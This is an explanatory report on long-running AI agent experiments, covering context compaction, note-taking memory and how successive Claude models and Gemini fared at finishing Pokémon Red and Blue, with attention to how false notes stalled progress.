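# Long-running AI agent experiments and the failure to learn from experience

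## How a language-model agent is kept running for weeks

In long-running AI agent experiments, people give a language model a goal and some tools, then leave it to work for days, weeks or months. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes in text, and in most current versions images, and produces more text. Most tests of these models consist of separate tasks, each started without any memory of the others. A run of several weeks on one job can also show whether the model does the job better in the fourth week than in the first, which is the source of much of the interest in these trials.

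The best-known trials date from 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 Anthropic began publicly streaming its model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red, and streams with other companies' models followed that year. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase. The AI Village, which opened in April 2025, has models from several companies work side by side. In 2026 agents began running a retail store and a café.

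### A loop around a fixed model

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself can only produce text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how common coding agents do this. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the history so far. The model's reply may include a request, in a fixed format, that names a tool and gives the values to use with it. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything to the model again. Each such round is a step. A Pokémon agent may use a step for only a few button presses, so a long game can take tens of thousands of steps.

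The model itself does not change during any of this. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, which are the same at step 50,000 as at step 1. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which comes from a company that sells a memory system for agents, gives three reasons why developers rarely change the weights after release. Updating them takes training equipment, training on new material can destroy old abilities (called catastrophic forgetting), and every altered model needs new evaluation and safety checks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories. The weights therefore have no natural place for what one shop's agent learns about its wholesaler.

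Fixed weights are a choice, though, and researchers are trying alternatives. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper about a model that adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by damaging it and having it repair the fault. None of the trials above used such a model. With fixed weights, all adaptation has to come through the input, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next, so anything the harness leaves out of the input has no effect on that step.

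### Why weeks do not fit

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares context windows with books, counting about 1.33 tokens per English word. Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window is slightly too small for *Great Expectations*. GPT 5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens can hold *War and Peace* with plenty of room left.

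A context window can hold only a small part of a run that lasts weeks. If, to keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the window holds 200,000 tokens and the run lasts 50,000 steps, then the window holds 100 steps, or 0.2% of the run. The full history comes to 100 million tokens, or more than 130 copies of *War and Peace*. A window of a million tokens would hold 1% of it.

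Larger windows have drawbacks. Anthropic's engineers report that every model shows some version of "context rot", becoming less accurate at recalling what is in its window as the window fills. Long inputs also cost more. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to produce with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### One full cycle

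Suppose that an agent runs an office shop. The cycle starts with a prompt. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of a real shopkeeper's prompt, which told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit from it, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. In the invented shop, the model responds to its prompt by asking to check the stock of sparkling water. The harness runs the check and adds the result to the context, showing that four cans are left. The agent orders fifty more, and some steps later an email from the wholesaler mentions a $15 delivery charge on every order. The agent uses its notes tool to record the charge in a file outside the context window, where it will remain after the email has left the window.

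After a hundred steps or so, the context window is nearly full. The harness then prompts the model to summarise its work so far and replaces the history with a fresh context containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to carry on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually do this, which is called compaction, at 90–95% of capacity. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that it removes 90–99% of the tokens. At step 101 the shop agent has one or two pages about its first hundred steps, plus its notes, if it opens them.

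The harness for Claude's Pokémon game, as michaelyliu6 describes it, triggers a summary after a set number of turns and pairs it with a knowledge base that Claude maintains. Some harnesses instead do a full reset, in which a new session starts from a handoff file alone. Anthropic has used such resets for a model that tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) repeats Anthropic's comparison of the underlying problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

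The second compaction is worse than the first in one respect. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), once a stretch of history is removed from the agent's context, the agent's only record of it is the summary, and the next summary draws on that one. Harnesses often keep the complete log on disk, but going back to it each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do it again for every query.

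### How long a lesson lasts in a summary

If a lesson exists only in the summary, and every compaction preserves it with the same probability *p* regardless of earlier compactions, it survives *n* compactions with probability *p*ⁿ. With an assumed *p* of 0.95, a lesson survives 50 compactions with probability of about 0.08. With an assumed *p* of 0.99, the probability is about 0.61. Fifty compactions would cover only about 5,000 steps, a tenth of the imaginary run above. Over all 500 or so compactions, a lesson with *p* = 0.99 has less than a 1% chance of surviving, and an even chance would require *p* of about 0.9986.

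Measured losses tend to be larger than that. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 31.5% of facts remained after three rounds of compaction, which gives a *p* of roughly 0.68.

Losses in successive compactions also do not seem to be independent. In a single run reported in *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) showed a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten made-up facts once, deleted the file they came from, and forced 108 compactions. The first summary contained none of the facts. Every later summary contained either all of them or none. In total, 106 summaries had none, and the two exceptions came after a file search happened to bring the facts back into view. Salle and colleagues found more gradual loss in stronger models given a task with three rules against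 cheating. On average, about 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 by the tenth. About 36% of the rules therefore remained, compared with the 3% expected if the first loss rate had continued. This must be partly because the models differ so much: summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. The formula shows the direction of the loss but is a poor predictor of whether any particular lesson will survive.

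Belcak and colleagues found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when their context was compacted often and kept short. Salle and colleagues saw the same in two models with million-token windows. They explain that in these benchmarks the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved in files, so the agent can re-read most of what a summary leaves out. This explanation doesn't extend to information that exists only in the conversation, which the agent can't re-read. In the real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A lesson from experience, such as "count the delivery charge before setting a price", is much more like an instruction about how to work than a description of what to build.

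Anthropic gave the AI agent running its office shop note-taking tools, explaining that the shop's full history would overwhelm the context window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a test in which a model read a long document containing twelve scattered facts. The model could recall between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end when it relied on repeated summaries, and about 95% when it could search stored text. But the test asked for the facts directly, which is a strong cue to search. An agent running a shop has to think to look up a wholesaler's email from three weeks ago without being asked about it.

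### Where learning can happen

Learning from experience means doing better at later tasks because of what happened in earlier ones. For an agent, the change that leads to this improvement can be in its context window, its notes or its weights.

An agent can use a lesson soonest when it is in the context window. If a supplier turned down an order ten steps ago, the refusal is still in the input, and the model can take account of it. After compaction, the lesson lasts only as long as each new summary includes it. Notes outlast compaction, but the agent has to write them and later reopen them. A lesson trained into the weights doesn't have to be looked up and takes no room in the window, but someone has to run the training, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

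Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared keeping experience in the context window with training it into the model's weights. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks, such as bugs in one code repository, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks without any learning, 49.4% with its earlier attempts in the window, and 51.6% when it was also trained on those attempts. The window therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement, but the streams were only 21 to 44 tasks long, much less than weeks of work. Training can matter more when the window is compacted. In the *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* experiment, 31.5% of facts remained after three rounds of summaries, while training the facts into the weights preserved 78.2%.

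"Continual learning" means learning that continues after a model's release. Many writers use the term for changes to the model's weights, but Tablan and colleagues also apply it to notes. Some disagreements about whether agents "can learn" come from different definitions of learning.

An agent's results can also improve without any learning from experience, when its developers supply a newer model or a better harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that, with the same compaction set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, while Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Opus 4.6 had not learned from Sonnet's failed searches; it was a different set of weights. Adding a folder to the harness where Sonnet 4.5 could write notes on what it found raised its score on a related test from 60.4% to 67.2%, but engineers, not the model, saw the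 need for the folder. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve.

To isolate the effect of learning, researchers have to keep the model and harness constant and compare the agent with the same agent without its history, as Mirtaheri and colleagues do. This is much harder in a shop or a months-long game, where the operators change things during the run. Andon Labs, for example, gave the office shopkeeper better tools after the first phase.

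### Five steps from event to changed behaviour

To learn through notes, the agent has to notice the lesson, record it, keep it, look it up and apply it. These five steps are this report's own division, not an established scheme. In the invented shop, sparkling water costs $1.00 a can, and the $15 delivery charge on an order of fifty adds 30 cents. The agent sells the cans at $1.25 and loses 5 cents on each. It can fail to learn from this at any of the five steps.

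1. Notice: the balance falls for three weeks, and the agent puts this down to slow sales. It never compares the price with the full cost of a can.
2. Record: while answering a customer the agent works out the 5-cent loss, then turns to the next message and writes nothing down. The calculation disappears at the next compaction.
3. Keep: the agent writes the rule in its notes. A week later it shortens the file and deletes the rule along with some old delivery dates.
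4. Look up: the rule is safe in a file called "suppliers". The agent prices a new drink straight from the wholesaler's list and does not open the file.
5. Apply: the agent opens the file, repeats the rule in its reasoning, and then lets a customer have the water for $1.25 because the customer asks nicely.

All five failures look the same from outside, because the shop keeps selling water at a loss. The remedies differ, and a harness can take over some of the steps. Looking up stored notes is the easiest to hand over. Saha gave one agent a store of four relevant notes, with tools and instructions for reading them, and it did not consult the store once in 114 turns. When the harness instead put the stored facts into the input after every compaction, they arrived all 138 times. A harness can also take over part of the noticing. The one that Tablan and colleagues built reports whether each task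 succeeded and prompts the agent for one rule in the form "when this, then that". The model still has to apply the rule, and it can agree to $1.25 even if the harness shows it the delivery charge at every step.

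## False notes in Claude's attempts to finish Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a children's video game from 1996. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures that fight for them, and wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders. The player then crosses a cave called Victory Road and fights a last series of battles. If all the player's creatures faint, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center (a sort of hospital) they visited. Losing for good is nearly impossible, so an agent with a wrong idea about the game can act on it for as long as someone keeps the program running.

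David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started having Claude play Pokémon Red as a side project in mid-2024. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 and the first model on the public stream, won three badges in about 35,000 steps. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) estimates that this took 140 hours, and compares it with the 26 hours an average player needs for the whole game. Commenters objected that the 26 hours came from people who already play video games.

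Anthropic's announcement covers little besides the badges. The specific mistakes are known mainly from people who watched the stream. An anonymous viewer wrote the two fullest accounts, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), and their friend Julian Bradshaw edited them. Some details below come from comments under those posts, and a few commenters were writing from memory.

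### What the harness gave Claude

At each step Claude received a screenshot and a block of text that the harness read from the game's memory. According to Liu, who writes as michaelyliu6, the text included the player's location and coordinates, money, badges, items and the health of each creature. Coloured squares over the screenshot showed where Claude could walk. Claude could press buttons, use a navigation tool to walk to a visible square, and edit its notes. Hershey told Engadget that he gave Claude access to the game's memory because it so often misread the screen. He did not give it a route, because he already knew that Claude could follow instructions.

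After each summary of the history, a second model, which viewers called the critic, read Claude's notes for contradictions and gaps and sent Claude its comments. The standing instructions also told Claude to use its notes and not to trust its own knowledge of the game. This was reasonable advice for a model with an unreliable memory of old walkthroughs, but it ranked whatever Claude had written down above what it had learned in training.

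Liu reproduces a note from this period in which Claude recorded that it was standing at the entrance to the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City. It was outside an ordinary house. A few steps later it tried to go in, nothing happened, and it corrected itself. This false note did almost no harm because Claude's first attempt to act on it clearly failed. The harmful notes were those that Claude could act on for days without any clear failure.

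### "Cleared Mt. Moon"

Mt. Moon is a multi-floor cave between an early Pokémon Center and Cerulean City. Sonnet 3.7 took 78 hours to get through it in the second streamed run. That run ended after 35,000 steps with two badges, because Claude kept circling the same places and never spoke to Bill, a character the player has to meet. Before the third run, Hershey gave Claude a larger memory system, with short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive.

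Partway through the cave in the third run, all of Claude's Pokémon fainted, and the game returned it to the Pokémon Center in front of the cave. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. Mills, who blogged about the episode as it happened, reports that Claude added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* and Engadget both report that Claude also deleted its notes on the routes through the cave, which it thought it no longer needed.

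After that, Claude kept walking into a cave that, according to its notes, it had already passed, and it decided it must have turned back by mistake. When it could not find the exit it expected, it lost a battle on purpose so that the game would send it to the Pokémon Center, which it believed was on the Cerulean side. It recorded this plan in a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy". Mills counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row. Each time, Claude celebrated at the Pokémon Center, spent a while looking for a road to Cerulean that does not exist, wandered back into the cave and lost again.

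Engadget presented the deliberate fainting as one of Claude's more novel solutions, but the reasoning that Mills quotes makes this hard to accept. The plan was new, but it made sense only if the note was true, and it took Claude back to where it had started. Claude eventually got through the cave in a little under three days, only slightly faster than in the run with the simpler memory.

### How one line steers thousands of steps

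"Belief" here is shorthand for a statement that Claude writes and then acts on. The Mt. Moon belief did its damage in stages.

When Claude wrote the false note "cleared Mt. Moon", the screens that had misled it were still in its context window, and it could have looked at them again in a later step. The next summary removed those screens and left the note without a source or any sign of doubt, so a guess now looked the same as an observation.

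The harness put Claude's notes into the prompt along with the instructions, so a false note that Claude wrote once could reappear at every step while the file stayed open. After each summary, that note was among the first things Claude read about where it was.

The line also made other evidence misleading. A screen showing the inside of Mt. Moon should have meant that the player was still crossing it, but the line implied that the player had gone the wrong way. Waking up at the Pokémon Center is the ordinary penalty for losing, but Claude had put the Pokémon Center past the cave, so every defeat seemed to bring the player closer to Cerulean.

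Finally, because of this belief, Claude wrote the strategy file, made up a route to Cerulean that it described as verified, and deleted the accurate notes. By then, erasing the original three words would not have been enough to correct the notes.

Claude misread what had happened, then quite reliably recorded the false lesson, kept it, looked it up and applied it. Only the first of the five steps from event to changed behaviour failed, so better note-taking would not have helped, and a more forgetful agent might have got out of the loop sooner.

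Claude had little to check the note against except the screen, which Sonnet 3.7 saw poorly. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous player who ran several models on a basic version of Hershey's harness, reports that Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 could barely make out the game even with the coloured squares. All three would keep acting on a mistake in their own history even when the screen plainly contradicted it, though Claude 3.7 was better at stopping to reject its earlier claims.

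Claude's knowledge of the game could also have served as a check on its notes. All the models' training included a lot of text about Pokémon Red, but the same tests show that this knowledge had little influence compared with text in the context window. That knowledge included the fact that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass outside the starting town. The models would still mistake his assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spend hundreds of steps trying to make the conversation work.

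The location label was the most reliable part of Claude's input, because the harness copied it from the game's memory. But the models in these tests often argued that the label must be wrong, and stopped only when instructed to trust it absolutely. At Mt. Moon, even trusting the label might not have corrected Claude's mistake, because the game uses the name Route 4 for the land on both sides of the cave.

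The critic was meant to catch this kind of error, but it backed the false note. Mills reports that it firmly told Claude that Mt. Moon was behind it. The critic was reading notes that Claude had written, so it inherited the mistake. *Research Notes* describes the same problem with its own version of the critic, which now and then picked up a false claim from the main conversation and passed it on. The player still found that the critic helped more than it hurt.

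A person who had lost eight battles in a row would probably also notice how long this was taking, but Claude had no such signal. *Research Notes* points out that models without lasting memory don't register how hard a task has been, so they rarely write down the solution to a puzzle that took them days. Claude also couldn't ask anyone for help. One viewer guessed that a hint from a human once an hour would have gotten it ten times further. Nobody tested this, but it fits with how little information Claude was missing.

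A few false notes can take up most of a run. Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude writes a harmful false note after every 2,000 steps of useful play and needs 8,000 steps to get rid of it. It then writes only one such note every 10,000 steps but spends 8,000 of them, or 80%, acting on it. If it got rid of each one in 500 steps, the share would fall to 20% and the run would go four times as fast. Writing false notes half as often would help exactly as much as getting rid of them twice as quickly. Real false notes vary enormously in how many steps they waste.

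Other false notes caused similar problems, and *Research Notes* collects several from the stream. Claude marked a house in Cerulean as explored without having seen the back half, which contained the way out of town, and then searched elsewhere for days. When a character told it to walk "up the gangplank" of a ship, it noted that it should press the up button, but the way onto the ship was down. In the same player's tests, a wrong label on the map could distract a model for hundreds of steps.

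*On getting unstuck* (2026) reports asking Claude Opus 4.7 what these episodes had in common. The model answered that Claude had written down something false and carried on as though it were true. Opus 4.7 had no memory of the earlier runs and was interpreting other people's accounts, but its answer does match those accounts.

### Four models at the same walls

By late April 2025 Sonnet 3.7 was in a different loop at Mt. Moon. It now had a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that returns the player to the entrance of a cave. More than 100 times, it went in, got stuck, dug its way out and started again. According to *Research Notes*, the run was finished in any case. To get further, Claude had to use another move, Cut, on one particular small tree, which it could not tell from the trees around it.

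Anthropic released four more models in 2025 before one got past this part of the game. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all reached it faster than Sonnet 3.7 had, but none got further in the story. They got stuck at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, and in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that make the player slide. Hershey left the harness mostly unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with more help from its harness, had finished the twin game Pokémon Blue in May.

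Better notes did not get Claude further in the game. When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it said the model greatly outperformed earlier ones on memory, and gave as an example a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written while playing Pokémon. Opus 4 still stopped where Sonnet 3.7 had. The way into Erika's gym was a tree that Claude kept walking past, and its notes could only include what it had noticed.

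### Opus 4.5: the same habits with better and worse results

Claude Opus 4.5 started a new run in late November 2025. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, earlier models took plenty of notes but seldom read them, and viewers used to guess whether Claude would open its notes. Opus 4.5 wrote usable directions and followed them, so it could usually repeat a task once it had written down how to do it. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

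Claude still got stuck at Erika's gym. For about 8,000 steps, or four days, it walked around the outside of the building. It knew the move Cut had something to do with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree it needed to cut was on the screen, but Claude was looking for an open path and walked past it. It eventually left for the Team Rocket Hideout, where it spent another 9,000 steps without using two arrow tiles to its left, because its goal lay to the right. When it returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost at once.

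The two episodes show how a belief can also weaken the one check Claude had left, which was looking at the screen. Claude could see well by the standards of earlier models. But according to the account, it ignored what was on the screen or saw things that weren't there, most often when it thought it was close to its goal. In the hideout it mistook a pair of tables, and later a grey wall, for the elevator. Looking again did not help much while the wrong idea was in the context window. Leaving helped at the gym, although Claude did not leave in order to get rid of the wrong idea.

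The next obstacle was Silph Co., an office building with many floors, where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way room. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that Opus 4.5, alone among the Claude models, was convinced that objects on the ground were worthless. It went from floor to floor for weeks. On the rare occasions when it saw the key, it usually mistook it for an unimportant character, even though the harness put a small text label on it. Silph Co. took just over 50,000 steps, against 29,000 for the entire game up to that point. Claude eventually picked up the key on one trip, for no reason viewers could identify.

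Opus 4.5 finished the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps, although people had expected it to be the real barrier. The Safari Zone is a park where the player can take only a limited number of steps, and Hershey had told The Information (2025) that Claude would struggle there because it was bad at finding efficient routes. Opus 4.5 searched the park methodically, recorded what it had covered, and found the move Surf. It left behind an item that it had mentioned earlier and would later need to exchange for the move Strength. But the item's location was in its notes, and it got there quickly when it had to go back.

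In the Cinnabar Mansion, the same note-taking failed badly. Claude needed 112,000 steps to find the Secret Key. The mansion has switches that open some barriers and close others, and Claude could not work out which switch did what. It kept writing mistaken conclusions in its notes. The viewer compared its eventual success to monkeys typing Shakespeare.

The layouts probably explain a good part of why notes worked so well in the Safari Zone and so badly in the mansion. The paths in the Safari Zone do not move, so correct notes about them stay correct and accumulate as Claude searches. In the mansion, "this corridor is blocked" may be true when Claude writes it and false after the next switch. A useful note would also have to record the positions of the switches, and Claude did not understand how the switches and the barriers were related. Its file could therefore fill up with statements that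 had each been accurate at some point but contradicted one another.

These stages add up to about 200,000 steps by the time Opus 4.5 left the mansion, about four fifths of them in Silph Co. and the mansion.

### Victory Road

Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road but could not solve it. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches, and Claude did not see the switches. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of what Opus 4.5 had needed, but then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for this, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

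*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes this to poor vision, but a commenter who had followed the run disagrees. They recall that Opus 4.6 did notice that one floor tile looked different, and sometimes said it might be a switch. More often it mistook the tile for an item and ignored it, or dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote a note on what a switch looks like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

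If the commenter remembers correctly, this was the reverse of the trouble at Mt. Moon. Claude had noticed the lesson, recorded it and used it successfully, and then deleted it. The two failures are connected because an agent that never clears out its files accumulates false and outdated entries, as in the mansion, while one that does has to judge which entries matter. Claude couldn't have learned from the file that one line about a floor tile had taken an enormous amount of work to get. The only evidence here is one viewer's memory of the incident, so it isn't clear how much time Claude lost by deleting the line.

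Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The viewers' account does not describe the model as a big improvement on Opus 4.6. It could see the switches, it dropped failing approaches sooner than Opus 4.5 had, and it avoided opponents who had ambushed every earlier Claude. It still had trouble acting on what it knew. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder that way.

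Hershey had also changed the harness so that Claude could zoom in on part of the screen and save screenshots to look at later. According to the account, neither tool was decisive, since Opus 4.7 saw the switches without zooming. Still, a screenshot preserves evidence that a written note such as "cleared Mt. Moon" discards, so Claude can check it again later. In Cerulean City, Claude had walked past the Pokémon Center, mistaking it for a shop because of its blue roof. When it later came to the actual shop, it went back to its screenshot and realised that the earlier building had been the Pokémon Center.

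Commenters pointed to two other changes. Claude could press the A button several times in one step during conversations and menus, so running away from the random fights in Victory Road used less of the context window and left more of it for the puzzles. It could also queue longer sequences of buttons. One commenter thinks that Opus 4.7 may have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground, even though it took fewer steps. Other changes weakened the harness. According to a reply under the post, Claude had lost the critic, the hints for reading the screen and much of the general advice.

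Luck also played a part. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when its team was full of creatures that could not learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. Without Dig, it could not abandon a half-solved cave on impulse, as Sonnet 3.7 had done more than 100 times. One viewer called Dig "kryptonite" for earlier Claudes. Another thought Dig would have slowed Opus 4.7 in Victory Road but not ended the run, since Claude had by then written good notes on the boulder puzzles and used them to solve several of the puzzles more than once. Nobody has run an older model on the new harness, or Opus 4.7 on the old one, so the contributions of the model, the harness and luck can't be separated.

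The clearest case of Claude applying a lesson from one attempt to the next came in the final battles. Claude narrowly lost to its rival, Blue. A viewer reports that Claude bought healing items and revives before trying again, and remembered in the last fight that it had a revive left. A few weeks earlier this might also have looked like luck, but the purchase addressed the exact reason for the defeat.

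The table puts the runs side by side. The three badges come from Anthropic, and nearly everything after them from viewers.

| Model | Date | Furthest point | Steps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | from February 2025 | three badges | about 35,000 | Mt. Moon, then a tree it could not pick out |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | mid to late 2025 | no further in the story than Sonnet 3.7 | fewer than Sonnet 3.7 to the same point | Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout |
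| Opus 4.5 | late 2025 to early 2026 | entered Victory Road | about 200,000 by the end of the mansion | Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion |
| Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | inside Victory Road | about 30,000 to reach it, then months more | switches under the boulders |
| Opus 4.7 | finished in May 2026 | end of the game | not comparable, since each step could hold more button presses | Victory Road |

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, which played after Opus 4.7, finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from screenshots alone.

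### Is Claude like a person with amnesia?

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares Claude to someone with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person cannot form new memories, who gets by on constant note-taking. Such a person reads their own notes as if a trusted stranger had written them, without remembering how sure they were or what they were looking at when they wrote them. A wrong note could mislead them for days, and a good one would let them act almost normally. Both happened to Opus 4.5. The post also suggests that Claude is patient because it can't remember enough of its going in circles to get bored.

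The comparison with amnesia explains less well why Claude got stuck in the first place. A person with amnesia who was searching a building for a key would look at an object on the floor, even without remembering yesterday's search. In much of the trouble in Silph Co. and at Erika's gym, the necessary information was on the screen and Claude misinterpreted it.

In another respect, the comparison with anterograde amnesia overstates Claude's ability to learn. People with the condition can usually still get faster at a task through practice, even when they don't remember having done it before. Claude's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn this way. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes learning the games as a child without being able to read the English text. Walking and using menus soon became automatic, so it was obvious which part was going wrong. Claude had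 to deliberate just as much over every part, however many times it had done it before.

Claude also had advantages that no patient has. It could re-read its most recent steps word for word until the next summary, although Sonnet 3.7 made little use of this. It had also read walkthroughs before it began, so Opus 4.5 knew what was in the Safari Zone and what it was for without having been there. A closer match would be a patient who had imperfectly memorised a guidebook before the illness, and whose doctors then advised them to ignore it.

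The post predicted that future Claudes would have the same limitations unless someone found a better solution to memory. Opus 4.7 did have them, since its weights were fixed like Sonnet 3.7's and it relied on notes, but it finished the game.

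## How much of the Pokémon trouble was a failure to learn

Opus 4.7 could learn only in the ways that earlier Claude models could, so some of the earlier models' trouble with Pokémon Red probably came from something other than a failure to learn.

An agent fails to learn when it meets the same problem again, under the same conditions, and does no better. If an agent takes 1,000 steps to cross a cave the first time and 900 the second, it has learned very little. If the second crossing takes 100 steps, it has learned well, and something other than a failure to learn made the first one slow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned in this sense after it lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water-type Pokémon. It spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that do well against Water types, then won the rematch.

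Pokémon runs rarely contain such a clean second attempt, so most of the evidence for a failure to learn comes from ruling out other explanations. An agent may also be slow because it reads the screen badly, gets too little help from its harness, lacks knowledge of the game, or plans badly.

### Reading the screen

If poor vision causes an agent's trouble with Pokémon, the agent should improve when it receives the contents of the screen as text, even if its own memory stays the same. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue in March 2025. Gemini could make little use of the Game Boy's pixels, so Zhang's harness read the game's memory and produced a text map. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without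 them. Poor vision therefore can't explain most of the mistakes Gemini still made with this harness.

Claude had less of the screen in text, and the boulder switches in Victory Road are a good test of its vision. Poor vision probably explains most of the months that Opus 4.6 spent there, and the loss of a note about switches explains some of the rest. Opus 4.7, which sees better, got through with the same kind of memory, although its harness had also changed. The viewer who remembers Opus 4.6's note says that it helped with later puzzles until Claude deleted it, which suggests that Claude could learn from finding a switch.

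Gemini's run suggests that the boulder puzzles would have been hard even for a model that could see the game well. Gemini received a text description of its surroundings and solved two of the four puzzles by itself, but it then made such slow progress on the others that Zhang added a tool for them.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Anthropic described the run only in a sentence of the launch announcement and a captioned time-lapse video. Qingze Hu points out in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) that Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

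Hu, a Pokémon fan, wrote a harness of about 800 lines to check the claim. Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes each turn. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes, and a summary replaced the history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, for $65.40. Sonnet 3.7, with far more help from its harness, had needed about 35,000 steps to win three badges. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns and estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns.

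Fable 5 has much better vision than earlier Claude models, but it also differs from them in everything else that training affects. Anthropic says it also makes better use of its notes, citing a test with a card game. Fable 5's win shows that an agent with fixed weights can finish a Pokémon game without help seeing the game, but not how much of the improvement came from better vision.

### Who learned between Gemini's two runs

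Separating the effect of the harness from that of the model requires runs in which only one of them changes. In the best-known pair of runs, both changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, after 106,505 steps and 813 hours. Its second run, with a newer version of the model and a finished harness that Zhang did not modify, took 36,801 steps and 406.5 hours. Steps averaged about 40 seconds in the second run, up from 27 in the first. The Safari Zone took 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second.

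Gemini started the second run with no memory of the first, so it could not have learned from that run. Zhang did most of the learning, by watching where Gemini got stuck during the first run and changing the harness. In terms of the five steps, Zhang noticed the lessons and recorded them in code or in the prompt, where Gemini could not delete them. The harness then supplied them, and Gemini only had to apply them.

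One of these lessons concerned tea, which the player has to bring to a thirsty guard in FireRed. Pokémon Blue has no tea, and the guard accepts any drink from a vending machine. Gemini mixed up the two games and spent many hours looking for tea. For the second run, Zhang told it to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about items and events. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this avoided several such mistakes but may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge.

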